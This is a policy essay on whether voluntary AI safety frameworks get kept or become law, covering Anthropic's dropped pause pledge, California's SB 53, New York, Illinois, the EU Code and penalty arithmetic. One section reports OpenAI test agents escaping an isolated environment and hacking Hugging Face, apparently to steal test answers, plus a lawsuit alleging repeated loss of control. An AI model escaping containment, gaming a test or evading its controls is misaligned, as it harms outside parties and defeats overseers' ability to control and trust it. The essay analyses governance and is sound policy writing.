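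Google's disputes were about what counts as a new release. It launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report a model's tests and limits, and published a short one about three weeks later. Google told TechCrunch that it had not published a card because the release was experimental. But the public could already use the model, and the White House commitment covers "all new significant model public releases". The commitment set no date for the report, so Google could claim to have kept it. Even so, the delay meant that people deciding whether to use the model in those first weeks had no report to consult.

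On 12 February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini 3 spends longer on hard problems. The update scored 84.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, against 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. Under its own framework, Google evaluates the risks again when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The Midas Project asked whether Google had published new evaluations. A spokesperson answered that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. The spokesperson later added that Google had done further safety evaluations, and that these supported the launch.

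Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro seven days after the update, with a separate model card. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had already been running on this newer model, which would make Google's first answer wrong. That is plausible but unproven. A puzzle score is also weak evidence of whether a model can help someone build a weapon, though it is hard to deny that more than doubling the score is a material increase in performance. Google may have kept its promise to test if it did carry out the further evaluations, but nobody outside the company can check because Google did not publish them. A complaint about OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, released the same month, also depended on whether the wording of OpenAI's framework was ambiguous.

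### Anthropic removes its promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy linked levels of ability to levels of protection, called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Anthropic promised to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its models improved faster than its safeguards, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which has no such promise. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call it the policy's most significant update yet.

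The new policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, if an AI could significantly help a moderately resourced team with expert backing create new chemical or biological weapons, the policy recommends that its developer make a strong argument that the model will not significantly raise the chance of catastrophe. Anthropic itself promises to apply at least its existing protections to a wider range of uses. It will follow the stricter recommendations if it is confident that the other relevant developers are doing the same.

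Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, the thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected, because its models passed the quick tests for biological knowledge but slower studies did not settle whether they were dangerous. Second, governments had moved slowly and cared more about competitiveness. Third, one company might be unable to provide the protections needed at higher levels, since RAND, a research institute, had judged that stopping the most capable state-backed thieves was "currently not possible".

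Gallagher reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME the reason was that the company could not make commitments on its own while its rivals were "blazing ahead". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also argues on safety grounds that if careful developers stopped, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose the chance to do safety research on the best models.

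Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and joined Anthropic in January 2025, had pushed for the change for about a year. He explained why in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Staff knew that if they declared a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, the policy would require a pause that could badly damage the company. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", though he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements.

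He also expects a long period in which a company can neither show that its models are safe nor convince the world that they are dangerous, and he argues that a company that paused then would seem to be raising a false alarm. He thinks some close rivals would treat the pause as an opportunity, so he does not see the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would stop if they trusted the others to stop. Anthropic's official account, by contrast, calls the situation a collective action problem.

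Karnofsky also says the promise was never as firm as people thought. METR's original proposal suggested an escape clause for a company whose competitors were racing ahead, and Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its policy. He accepts that Anthropic was responsible for making the promise seem firmer.

Readers of Karnofsky's post objected strongly. One commented that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Another said the change broke a meaningful promise on which people had based career decisions. Karnofsky answered that there was probably some truth in this, but that he had seen few specific examples of who had promised what. Several critics argued that a company has not committed itself to pausing if it can drop the commitment when the time comes. One also raised Karnofsky's family's financial stake in Anthropic.

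Anthropic did not break its rule, since by its own account no model had reached the levels that required a pause before the company rewrote it. Karnofsky says the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing those thresholds within two years, so Anthropic might soon have had to pause under the old rule. The Seoul text permits changes if a company publishes its reasons, and Anthropic published them at length. But paragraph IV is much weaker if a signatory can drop a promise not to build a dangerous model by explaining why.

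Anthropic's reasons are better than critics allow in one respect. Under the old policy, its own staff had to find the danger, and the company would be penalised if they did. INPO's inspectors grade nuclear plant owners, but Anthropic had no equivalent, so a heavier penalty for admitting danger gave it a stronger motive not to see any. An outside judge would have fixed that problem just as well as removing the penalty did, and would have let Anthropic keep its promise.

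Critics have the stronger argument about what Anthropic lost. Its offer to follow stricter standards if its rivals do resembles the bargain among Ostrom's irrigators, but the irrigators had guards who told them whether others were complying, and AI developers have no equivalent. Within days of each other in 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, but neither offered to go first. Both set the condition that several companies in several countries, including China, stop at the same time on terms that everyone can verify.

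Dropping the promise did little harm to Anthropic's reputation. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute urged the company to reverse the decision but still ranked it first five months later.

### When companies held back

Anthropic did follow its policy when it required something difficult but possible. In May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections, which it had not needed before. They included classifiers, separate programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic added the protections because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low, though it had not established that the model was dangerous.

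Karnofsky is sure that Anthropic would not have made its models so hard to trick without something very like the policy. The work required getting dozens of decisions right, including which customers to exempt and how to handle harmless requests that the classifiers blocked. Many of the people involved had other priorities, and a public goal gave them a reason to help. Karnofsky is not impartial, but his account is more specific than most claims about codes. He is also unsure whether the effort was worth it, because after nine months and an expensive trial Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

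Anthropic met its promise about misuse in full, but met its promise about theft partly by narrowing it. On 14 May 2025 it changed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer had to protect model weights against sophisticated insiders. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic called this a minor revision. Karnofsky recalls that staff had disagreed about whether the standard covered such insiders, and thinks it would have been unrealistic to defend against them in the time available.

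According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several other companies also released models with extra safeguards in 2025, after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. This fits what happened with Responsible Care, whose members seem to have followed the parts that also served their own interests. AI companies had a similar incentive, because a company whose model helped cause an attack would suffer badly, and adding a classifier costs far less than pausing.

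In April 2026 Anthropic went further and limited the release of Mythos, a model that could find and exploit unknown software flaws without human guidance. According to the Future of Life Institute, Mythos identified thousands of such flaws across nearly every major operating system and browser, sometimes for under $50 a run. Anthropic gave up sales to the general public until June, when it released Fable 5, a successor with safeguards. The US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend Fable 5 within days, citing national security.

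Anthropic decided against a general release of Mythos two months after it dropped its promise to pause, so that promise cannot have caused the decision. A general release would have given criminals a means of attacking Anthropic's own customers, which was probably reason enough to hold the model back. Such restraint is real and valuable, but it gives little assurance that a developer would do the same when the danger is less obvious and rival models are just as good.

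Anthropic also gave up a Pentagon contract rather than allow unrestricted use of its model, because it was concerned about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. The institute's reviewers still criticised its other military work.

Anthropic has also promised to let outsiders check its account of the risks. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* introduced regular Risk Reports. A later version requires an outside review when a report covers models that cross the policy's threshold for automating AI research and the public version of the report omits important evidence. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company, must approve the reviewers, who cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers see a nearly complete report and publish their own judgement, including on whether the omissions are reasonable.

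Such reviewers would know far more than Wang and colleagues or SaferAI, who worked only from published documents. But when Anthropic announced version 3.0, it said that its current models did not yet require an outside review and that it was still running pilots. The policy calls the practice an experiment because no established organisations or procedures exist for it. The trust can also request a review. Anthropic promises to share each full report with at least 200 employees, who could object if the public version left out too much.

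Karnofsky expects the company to find it easier to be honest in these reports now that admitting danger no longer triggers a pause. Reviewers who see the evidence could test whether he is right, but they could not delay a model, because the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy normally make the final decision.

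## Do voluntary codes lead to laws or hold them off?

When frontier developers wrote their safety frameworks, no court could enforce them. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to follow their own frameworks, and New York and Illinois have approved similar laws.

On one view, codes should lead to laws. An industry tries out a rule, legislators see that it is practical, and they write the tested parts into a statute. NAGPRA borrowed procedures from museums that had already returned remains, and Congress required the registration of medical trials two years after journal editors did. On the opposite view, a code protects an industry from legislation, because politicians who can point to promises feel less need to act. Or they pass a law that requires only what companies already do, and that low standard is hard to raise later.

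### Gene-splicing rules that replaced a statute

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and have bacteria copy the result, called recombinant DNA. Some feared that a bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and infect people. In July 1974 a group led by the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues to put off the riskiest experiments. About 140 people, mostly scientists, met the following February at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast. They agreed that most of the work could resume under safeguards matched to its estimated danger, and that a few experiments should wait.

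The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned this agreement into guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, from an ordinary laboratory bench to a sealed room, and banned some experiments. Universities had to comply to keep their NIH grants.

The NIH's rules did not bind companies, which had no NIH grants to lose, and this gap helped bring the issue to Congress. In 1977 Senator Edward Kennedy backed a bill to create a national commission that would regulate recombinant DNA research wherever it took place. Biologists lobbied hard against it, new experiments suggested the danger was smaller than people had feared, and Kennedy withdrew his support that autumn. A milder House proposal, which would have extended the NIH's rules to companies, died in 1978. Congress never passed a statute aimed at such research.

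The NIH guidelines helped hold off a federal law, because its opponents could say that a working system already existed. The guidelines also served as a model for local law. In 1977 Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, made them binding on every laboratory in the city, including commercial ones, and added some rules of its own. The city council was dealing with frightened residents and had no expertise in molecular biology, so a ready-made text was very useful to it.

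The NIH enforced the grant condition. In 1980 Martin Cline, a blood specialist at the University of California, Los Angeles, treated two patients with an inherited anaemia, one in Israel and one in Italy, using bone marrow cells into which he had put recombinant DNA. His university's review committee had not approved the experiment. The NIH concluded that he had broken its rules, and he lost federal grants and resigned as head of his division. The rules applied to his work abroad because he had federal funding. A company scientist without federal grants could not have been penalised in this way.

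The lack of a statute on recombinant DNA did little visible harm. The NIH began relaxing its guidelines within three years as the evidence of danger weakened, which would have been harder if Congress had fixed the details in law. But nobody knew in 1975 that the danger would turn out to be small. If a laboratory had caused an outbreak, Congress's failure to pass the 1977 bills would look like a serious mistake.

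### Why an industry might act first

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), by the economists Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, explains why companies might cut pollution before any law requires it. They assume that campaigning for a law takes time and money, so the public does it only when the law would benefit them enough. Companies can therefore prevent a campaign by cutting pollution just enough that a law is no longer worth campaigning for.

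In a simplified version of their model, the public campaigns if

V(L) − V(z) > K

where L is the cut in pollution that a law would impose, z is the cut that companies make voluntarily, V is what a cut is worth to the public, and K is the cost of campaigning. Suppose a law would remove 50 tonnes of a pollutant, each tonne removed is worth $2 million to residents, and a campaign costs $30 million. If the companies remove 35 tonnes themselves, the other 15 are worth $30 million, which only just covers the campaign, so residents stay at home.

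| Cost of campaigning | Cut needed to prevent a law | What companies avoid |
|---|---|---|
| $30 million | 35 tonnes | 15 tonnes |
| $10 million | 45 tonnes | 5 tonnes |
| $0 | 50 tonnes | Nothing |

Companies do more voluntarily as the threat of a law grows, until the threat is so strong that they may as well wait for the law. The residents in the first row are no worse off with the voluntary cut. A law would have given them $100 million of benefit but required a $30 million campaign, while the voluntary cut gives them $70 million for free. Maxwell and his colleagues worked out the conditions under which voluntary cuts benefit everyone once the cost of politics is counted. Their full model also includes companies lobbying and competing with each other.

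They tested the idea on state totals from the Toxics Release Inventory, the database that King and Lenox also used. They used membership of conservation groups as a proxy for the threat of regulation, since people who already belong to a group are easier to organise. Releases fell faster in states with more members and in states that started with more pollution. This supports the model, but people in such states may also have pressed companies directly, bought greener products or elected stricter officials, and the heaviest polluters may have been able to cut releases most cheaply.

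Companies can respond to the threat of a law whether or not they have signed a code, so the result also doesn't mean that a written code made the difference. King and Lenox found that members of the chemical industry's code improved no faster than other firms.

The model also depends on the voluntary cut being real and lasting. A chimney filter stays in place after the campaign ends, but a company can withdraw a promise about future conduct once the political threat has passed. If residents expected that, a promise to cut 35 tonnes would not stop them from campaigning. Anthropic's promise to pause, which it dropped in February 2026, concerned future conduct.

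### What California kept and what it dropped

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, wrote the first American bill to regulate frontier developers' safety practices. His SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million to train. It would have made compulsory the written safety protocols that companies were already adopting. It also went well beyond their practice by requiring developers to be able to shut a model down completely, hire outside auditors every year and refrain from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

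Amendments weakened the bill somewhat before it reached the governor. Earlier drafts would have created a state division to oversee developers, but the amended bill gave that work to the attorney general (Carnegie Endowment 2024). OpenAI's leaders opposed the bill, and eight of California's representatives in Congress wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that its concerns were "hypothetical", according to Mission Local. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

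He then asked a group of experts what should replace it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which the state would let companies design their own safety practices but require them to publish what they were doing so that others could check. Wiener's second bill, SB 53, followed that approach, and Newsom signed it in September 2025.

SB 53 also became weaker in the legislature. According to an early California State Assembly analysis, the bill set no standards for the companies' plans. In July 2025 Wiener added compulsory outside audits starting in 2030, but the final text drops them and only requires companies to disclose whether they used an outside evaluator. The September amendments also lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million and, for some types of incident, required companies to report only those that caused harm, according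 to a later Assembly analysis. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the changes to lobbying by the technology industry.

The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) took effect in January 2026. Its strictest duties fall on developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and had over $500 million in revenue the year before. They must publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents to the state within 15 days. They may not make misleading statements about their compliance. The framework must address catastrophic risks, which the act defines as those that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage.

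Under the law, a company that changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons, much as the Seoul signatories had promised to do. The law therefore formally allows companies to loosen their own commitments. It does not include the strongest Seoul promise, which was to hold back models that are too dangerous.

### New York, Illinois and Europe

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature passed a stricter version that barred developers from deploying models with an unreasonable risk of death or injury, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought it close to California's SB 53. *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2026) found that the act copies much of the Californian text, including most of the legislature's stated findings. New York added an office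 that will receive the companies' reports and can write further transparency rules. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California.

Illinois approved SB 315 in 2026. It follows the same pattern but requires outside audits, a requirement that California and New York had both considered and dropped.

In the European Union, the law came before the code. The AI Act, passed in 2024, imposes duties on the developers of general-purpose models, and independent experts wrote a voluntary Code of Practice to explain how developers can meet them. Companies, researchers and campaigners commented on the drafts. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, although the Act still applies to it.

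The European Code stayed closest to the promise made at Seoul. Each signatory still sets its own criteria in advance for deciding whether a model's risks are acceptable, and must not go ahead unless they are. The Code also calls for outside evaluators, but a company can do without them if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe or if it cannot find anyone qualified. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, fine developers and require them to withdraw a model from the market.

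| Rule | Taken from company practice | Dropped or left out | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Written safety protocol | A new state oversight division | 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, 30% for a repeat, mainly after harm |
| California SB 53 (in force) | Published framework, changeable with reasons | Shutdown ability, compulsory audits, any duty to hold back a model | $1 million per violation |
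| New York RAISE Act (in force January 2027) | The same, largely copied from SB 53 | Ban on unreasonably risky models, compulsory outside evaluation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU Code, backed by the AI Act | Framework with risk tiers, and a decision whether to proceed | Outside evaluation in every case | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of American bills up to June 2026 by the Washington research institute CSIS, found that the most demanding bills had failed, while modest ones that matched what companies already did had become law. Supporters of the view that voluntary codes are prototypes for laws can point out that legislators copied companies' frameworks almost whole. But the record also fits the view that codes hold laws off, because what California and New York dropped was mostly what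 companies were not already doing.

### The first complaint under SB 53

Within weeks of SB 53 taking effect, a watchdog called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking it. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said it was the first model to reach the "High" level for cybersecurity under the company's framework, meaning it might help someone cause significant harm by hacking. The Midas Project argued that this level also required safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, such as by deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

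OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident in our compliance" (Nolan 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). It said the extra safeguards applied only when a model combined high cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long periods. GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in its tests, and the company's internal safety group agreed. OpenAI conceded that its framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified this in the safety report published with the model.

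The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not be sure about the model's autonomy. The company admits that it has no definitive way to measure autonomy and relies on substitute tests. An earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led public rankings for completing tasks unaided. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the campaign group Encode, read the framework and did not find it ambiguous. Gallagher adds that OpenAI acknowledged on page 29 of the safety report that the safeguards might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

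OpenAI's position is weak on timing. The statute allows a company that finds its own rule unclear to amend it before a release, and explaining the rule in the same document that announces the model looks like fitting the rule to the product. OpenAI has a better case on substance, because a requirement meant for autonomous models from the start would be sensible. But only its staff know what they meant when they wrote it.

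The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but could not confirm or deny any investigation. There is no record of public action over the release since then. California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* lets only the attorney general sue for the penalty, so a watchdog that spots a breach of a safety framework can only report it, whereas every programmer who owns copyright in Linux can enforce its licence.

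### A thinner document for the law

Anthropic supported SB 53, and its Responsible Scaling Policy was the most detailed framework in the industry. But according to Gallagher, just before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. This framework defines levels of risk but does not tie binding safeguards to them. She argues that no court can therefore enforce the detailed policy, while the legally binding one leaves almost everything to the company's discretion.

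The law made this choice predictable. SB 53 penalises a company for breaking its own framework but sets no minimum for what the framework must promise, so each additional promise adds legal risk and no legal benefit. A careful lawyer would advise any developer to promise less. Anthropic could also argue that a policy it revises several times a year is a poor basis for penalties, and that it would hesitate to set ambitious goals if missing one by three days could bring a lawsuit.

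Those are decent reasons for having two documents, but they do not explain why the binding one should contain so little. For example, Anthropic had already put classifiers on its strongest models to block help with biological weapons, and could have made some version of that commitment enforceable with little extra effort. The law also covers the longer policy to some extent, because SB 53 forbids false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. The attorney general could therefore act if Anthropic described safeguards that it did not have.

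California's SB 53 is the clearest evidence for the view that codification can lock in a weak standard. Before the law, Anthropic and other companies competed through their public promises for the approval of researchers, customers and staff. The law gave companies a reason to write a second, more legally cautious set. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, said it asked companies to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice".

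### What a million-dollar penalty can deter

SB 53's $1 million penalty cap is the S in the compliance condition, C < p × S + B. Gallagher reported in spring 2026 that Anthropic's revenue was nearing $20 billion a year, or about $1 million every 26 minutes.

Suppose such a company has a new model that will bring in a tenth of its revenue, and its framework requires a safeguard that would take another week to finish. Waiting would cost about $38 million in lost sales. Leaving aside other benefits of compliance, the company should wait only if the expected penalty is larger.

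| Penalty | Amount for this company | Chance of paying it that would justify waiting |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | None is high enough |
| SB 53 as first proposed, one violation | $10 million | None is high enough |
| SB 53, 50 violations | $50 million | 77% |
| EU AI Act, 3% of turnover | $600 million | 6.4% |

The third row matters because the statute sets the cap "per violation" without explaining how to count violations. No court has yet decided whether each day or each customer counts separately, and if they did, the total could grow quickly. Restoring the original $10 million figure would not change the company's decision, but a fine based on turnover would if the company thought there was a modest chance of paying it.

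In practice B is not zero. A company that a court found to have broken its own safety rules would also face awkward questions from business customers and investors, and might lose staff. SB 53's whistleblower protections raise p, since employees are the people most likely to know of a breach. Some duties in the law, such as publishing a framework, cost a large developer almost nothing, so even a small penalty should stop a company from missing the deadline by six months, as xAI did after Seoul. But the cap on penalties is far too low to deter a breach when compliance would delay an important release.

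### An incident that nobody had to report

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some of their safeguards switched off, in an isolated computing environment with no internet access. Agents built on two models, one of them unreleased, found a previously unknown software flaw, escaped and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to steal the answers to the test. About 700 agents took part in the attack, according to Mission Local. KQED reported that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own tests.

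California's law did not require OpenAI to report the attack to anyone. At a hearing on 10 August, an official from the governor's emergency services office said that it "did not meet the threshold". *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains why. California, New York and Illinois use the same four categories to define a reportable incident. Three require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls, but only outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour, and only if the incident shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena thought the last condition was the hardest to meet, because nobody was hurt and the financial damage was small.

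They also object that officials would often need the report to judge whether the conditions for requiring it are met. A company must give the state a summary of what happened only after deciding that a model was deceptive and that catastrophe has become more likely.

Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the attack. He may be right, because it counted a model acting without a user's request as a possible safety incident. But it also required that the event increase the risk of critical harm, so OpenAI could have argued that the attack didn't qualify. Calvin makes a stronger point, that annual audits would have been under way by 2026. The outside investigators who did examine the attack had OpenAI's permission, looked at 18 days of activity and agreed not to assess how well the company had responded.

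In August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53, a law it had once opposed, to models still in training or testing. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that OpenAI was the first major developer to seek changes to the law. The company proposed that developers monitor for conduct that could bypass "a third party's security controls" and expose that party's confidential information. This would cover the attack on Hugging Face, but apparently not attacks by agents on the developer's own systems, which California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, says have also happened at OpenAI.

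The law may have had some effect inside OpenAI. According to Fortune (2026), the company said in August that a forthcoming model, Astra, had reached a critical safety threshold for hacking, and that it had paused some internal work on the model until stronger security controls were in place. OpenAI has had a legal duty to follow its framework since January. But it was also under investigation and had just embarrassed itself in front of its industry, so the pause is weak evidence that the law had an effect.

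### A lawsuit under older law

Bonta announced a formal investigation in August and subpoenaed OpenAI in late September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On 16 November he sued the company in San Francisco. The department's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of testing models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment and of missing signs, weeks earlier, that its agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that the suit also accuses the company of obstructing the investigation by withholding details of other incidents. No court has ruled on these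 allegations.

The complaint's first page cites two statutes, California's unfair competition law and its public nuisance law, both much older than SB 53. The state argues that OpenAI told the public it tested its models under strict control and then "failed to comply with its own internal policies", which makes the assurances misleading under unfair competition law. That law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, and California courts have often counted one violation for each person misled. At the maximum, 400 misled customers would match SB 53's cap.

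The suit shows that a voluntary promise can create legal exposure without any statute aimed at AI. OpenAI's assurances did not prevent the state from suing, and the state could use them without first copying them into law. That month, four campaign groups relied on the same unfair competition law in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies. They want a court order, not money. Their case is harder because it treats the companies' whole approach to development as unlawful, while the attorney general can point to particular incidents.

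### Should companies write the standards?

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who has since joined OpenAI, has defended the decision not to set standards in SB 53. In Gallagher's summary, he argues that AI is changing too fast for legislators to say what good safety practice is, so its developers should take the lead. The history of recombinant DNA supports this argument. Biologists knew more than senators did in 1977, and the NIH could loosen its rules when the evidence changed. If legislators had written a safety test for AI models in 2023, it would probably have been useless by 2026.

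The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) gives a related defence. Governments may entrench bad rules if they act early or miss their chance if they wait, but a law that forces companies to disclose what they do produces the evidence for better rules later. On this view SB 53 is itself a prototype, and Ziosi and her colleagues call it a first step that California will need to strengthen.

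That defence works only if the law produces evidence, and so far it has produced little. ARI, which campaigns for AI regulation, warned in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state had no systematic way to verify compliance and would have to rely on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. That has mostly proved true. The public learned of the July attack from Hugging Face and OpenAI, and of the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute from a watchdog that read the safety report. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly committee responsible, said in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

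Gallagher accepts that politicians should not write technical standards but denies that companies are the only alternative. In the United States, a private expert board supervised by a federal regulator writes the accounting rules that auditors apply to companies. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed something similar for AI, in which the government would set the outcomes and license competing private bodies to work out how to achieve them. No such body exists for AI yet, and starting one would take years. Gallagher's proposal still answers Ball's main point, because an expert board can revise a standard as quickly as a company can and has no product to sell.

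Her argument also shows the limit of Illinois's audits. An auditor who checked whether Anthropic had followed its compliance framework would probably say yes, because the framework requires so little. In the chemical industry, certified audits made no measurable difference to emissions.

### Can a weak law be raised?

Legislators are already trying to go beyond SB 53. Illinois added the audits that California had removed. A Californian bill, the Assure Act, would place outside safety auditors in major AI companies and extend the state's rules to more companies and to the development of models (Washenko, 2026, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*). Illinois acted before the July attack, but the Californian bill came after it, and voluntary codes seem easier to challenge after a public failure. The recombinant DNA bills failed in years when nothing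 went wrong, and utilities kept their voluntary coal-ash plan until a dam collapsed.

At the federal level, voluntary arrangements have done more to hold off a law. After Anthropic restricted its Mythos model in April 2026, the White House considered requiring developers to prove such models safe before release. The executive order it issued in June set up only a voluntary scheme, under which companies can give the government early access to their models. By then the leading developers had signed testing agreements with a federal AI centre, so officials had a working alternative to a mandatory scheme. The administration also generally opposes regulation, and might have chosen a voluntary scheme anyway.

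The Great American AI Act is still a draft federal proposal and imposes no duties or penalties. The most important question for the states is whether a federal statute would override theirs. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws, and proposed no federal requirement for safety frameworks or independent checks. SB 53 and the RAISE Act already let a developer comply by meeting an equivalent federal rule. A federal law that copied SB 53 and barred the states from going further would cancel Illinois's audits and block the Assure Act, and only Congress could then raise the standard.

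## What could make AI developers keep promises that no statute covers?

California's SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, but not to keep promises they make elsewhere. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, promising to monitor what their models can do, submit to independent audits and have a board committee review their progress. President Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #83*, 2026). He called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

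The accord has a cost C but supplies no sanction S in the condition C < p × S + B. A sanction would have to come from someone else who controls something developers need. Government officials, customers, courts and employees have all pressured developers, though seldom over a broken safety promise.

### Government testers

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tests frontier models under voluntary agreements with developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first ones in 2024. In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed too, and the government renegotiated the two older agreements, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. CAISI can evaluate models before and after public release.

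An executive order of 2 June 2026 added another voluntary arrangement. The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test of models' hacking ability to decide which count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Morgan Lewis' *Executive Order Promotes Public-Private Cooperation on AI Innovation and Security* (2026). The order expressly rules out compulsory licensing.

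A company that stays out faces no penalty. But it may find it harder to win government contracts or become a trusted partner, according to the lawyers Levi, Ridgway and colleagues in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*. Contracts and partner status are the government's main means of influence under the order, though a request can sometimes be enough. In June, OpenAI delayed the full public launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and limited the model to a small group of vetted partners, according to Reuters' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026).

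The government's concern that month was national security. There is no public case of its testers objecting that a company had broken its own safety framework, and outsiders would probably not find out about a private objection. The White House finished its testing framework in August but showed it only to companies it had invited, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had still not published the text on 10 September. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises a Wall Street Journal story that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on the models it reviews while they put the June order into effect.

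The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objected that outsiders would not know the test criteria or who the trusted partners were. Smaller developers may have to decide whether to take part without seeing the terms. Critics quoted in Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) warned that officials could be quietly deciding who gets a head start.

Some of this secrecy is sensible, since developers could train their models to pass a hacking test if it were published. But the government could safely list which models it had tested and when. Public lists exposed museums' delays better than fines did, and no comparable list exists for AI.

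CAISI is also exposed to politics. Its current director got the job after his predecessor, a former Anthropic employee, was reportedly out within four days.

### The order to cut off Fable 5

The government showed much greater power on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models it had released three days earlier. The department's letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the directive an escalation in the use of export controls.

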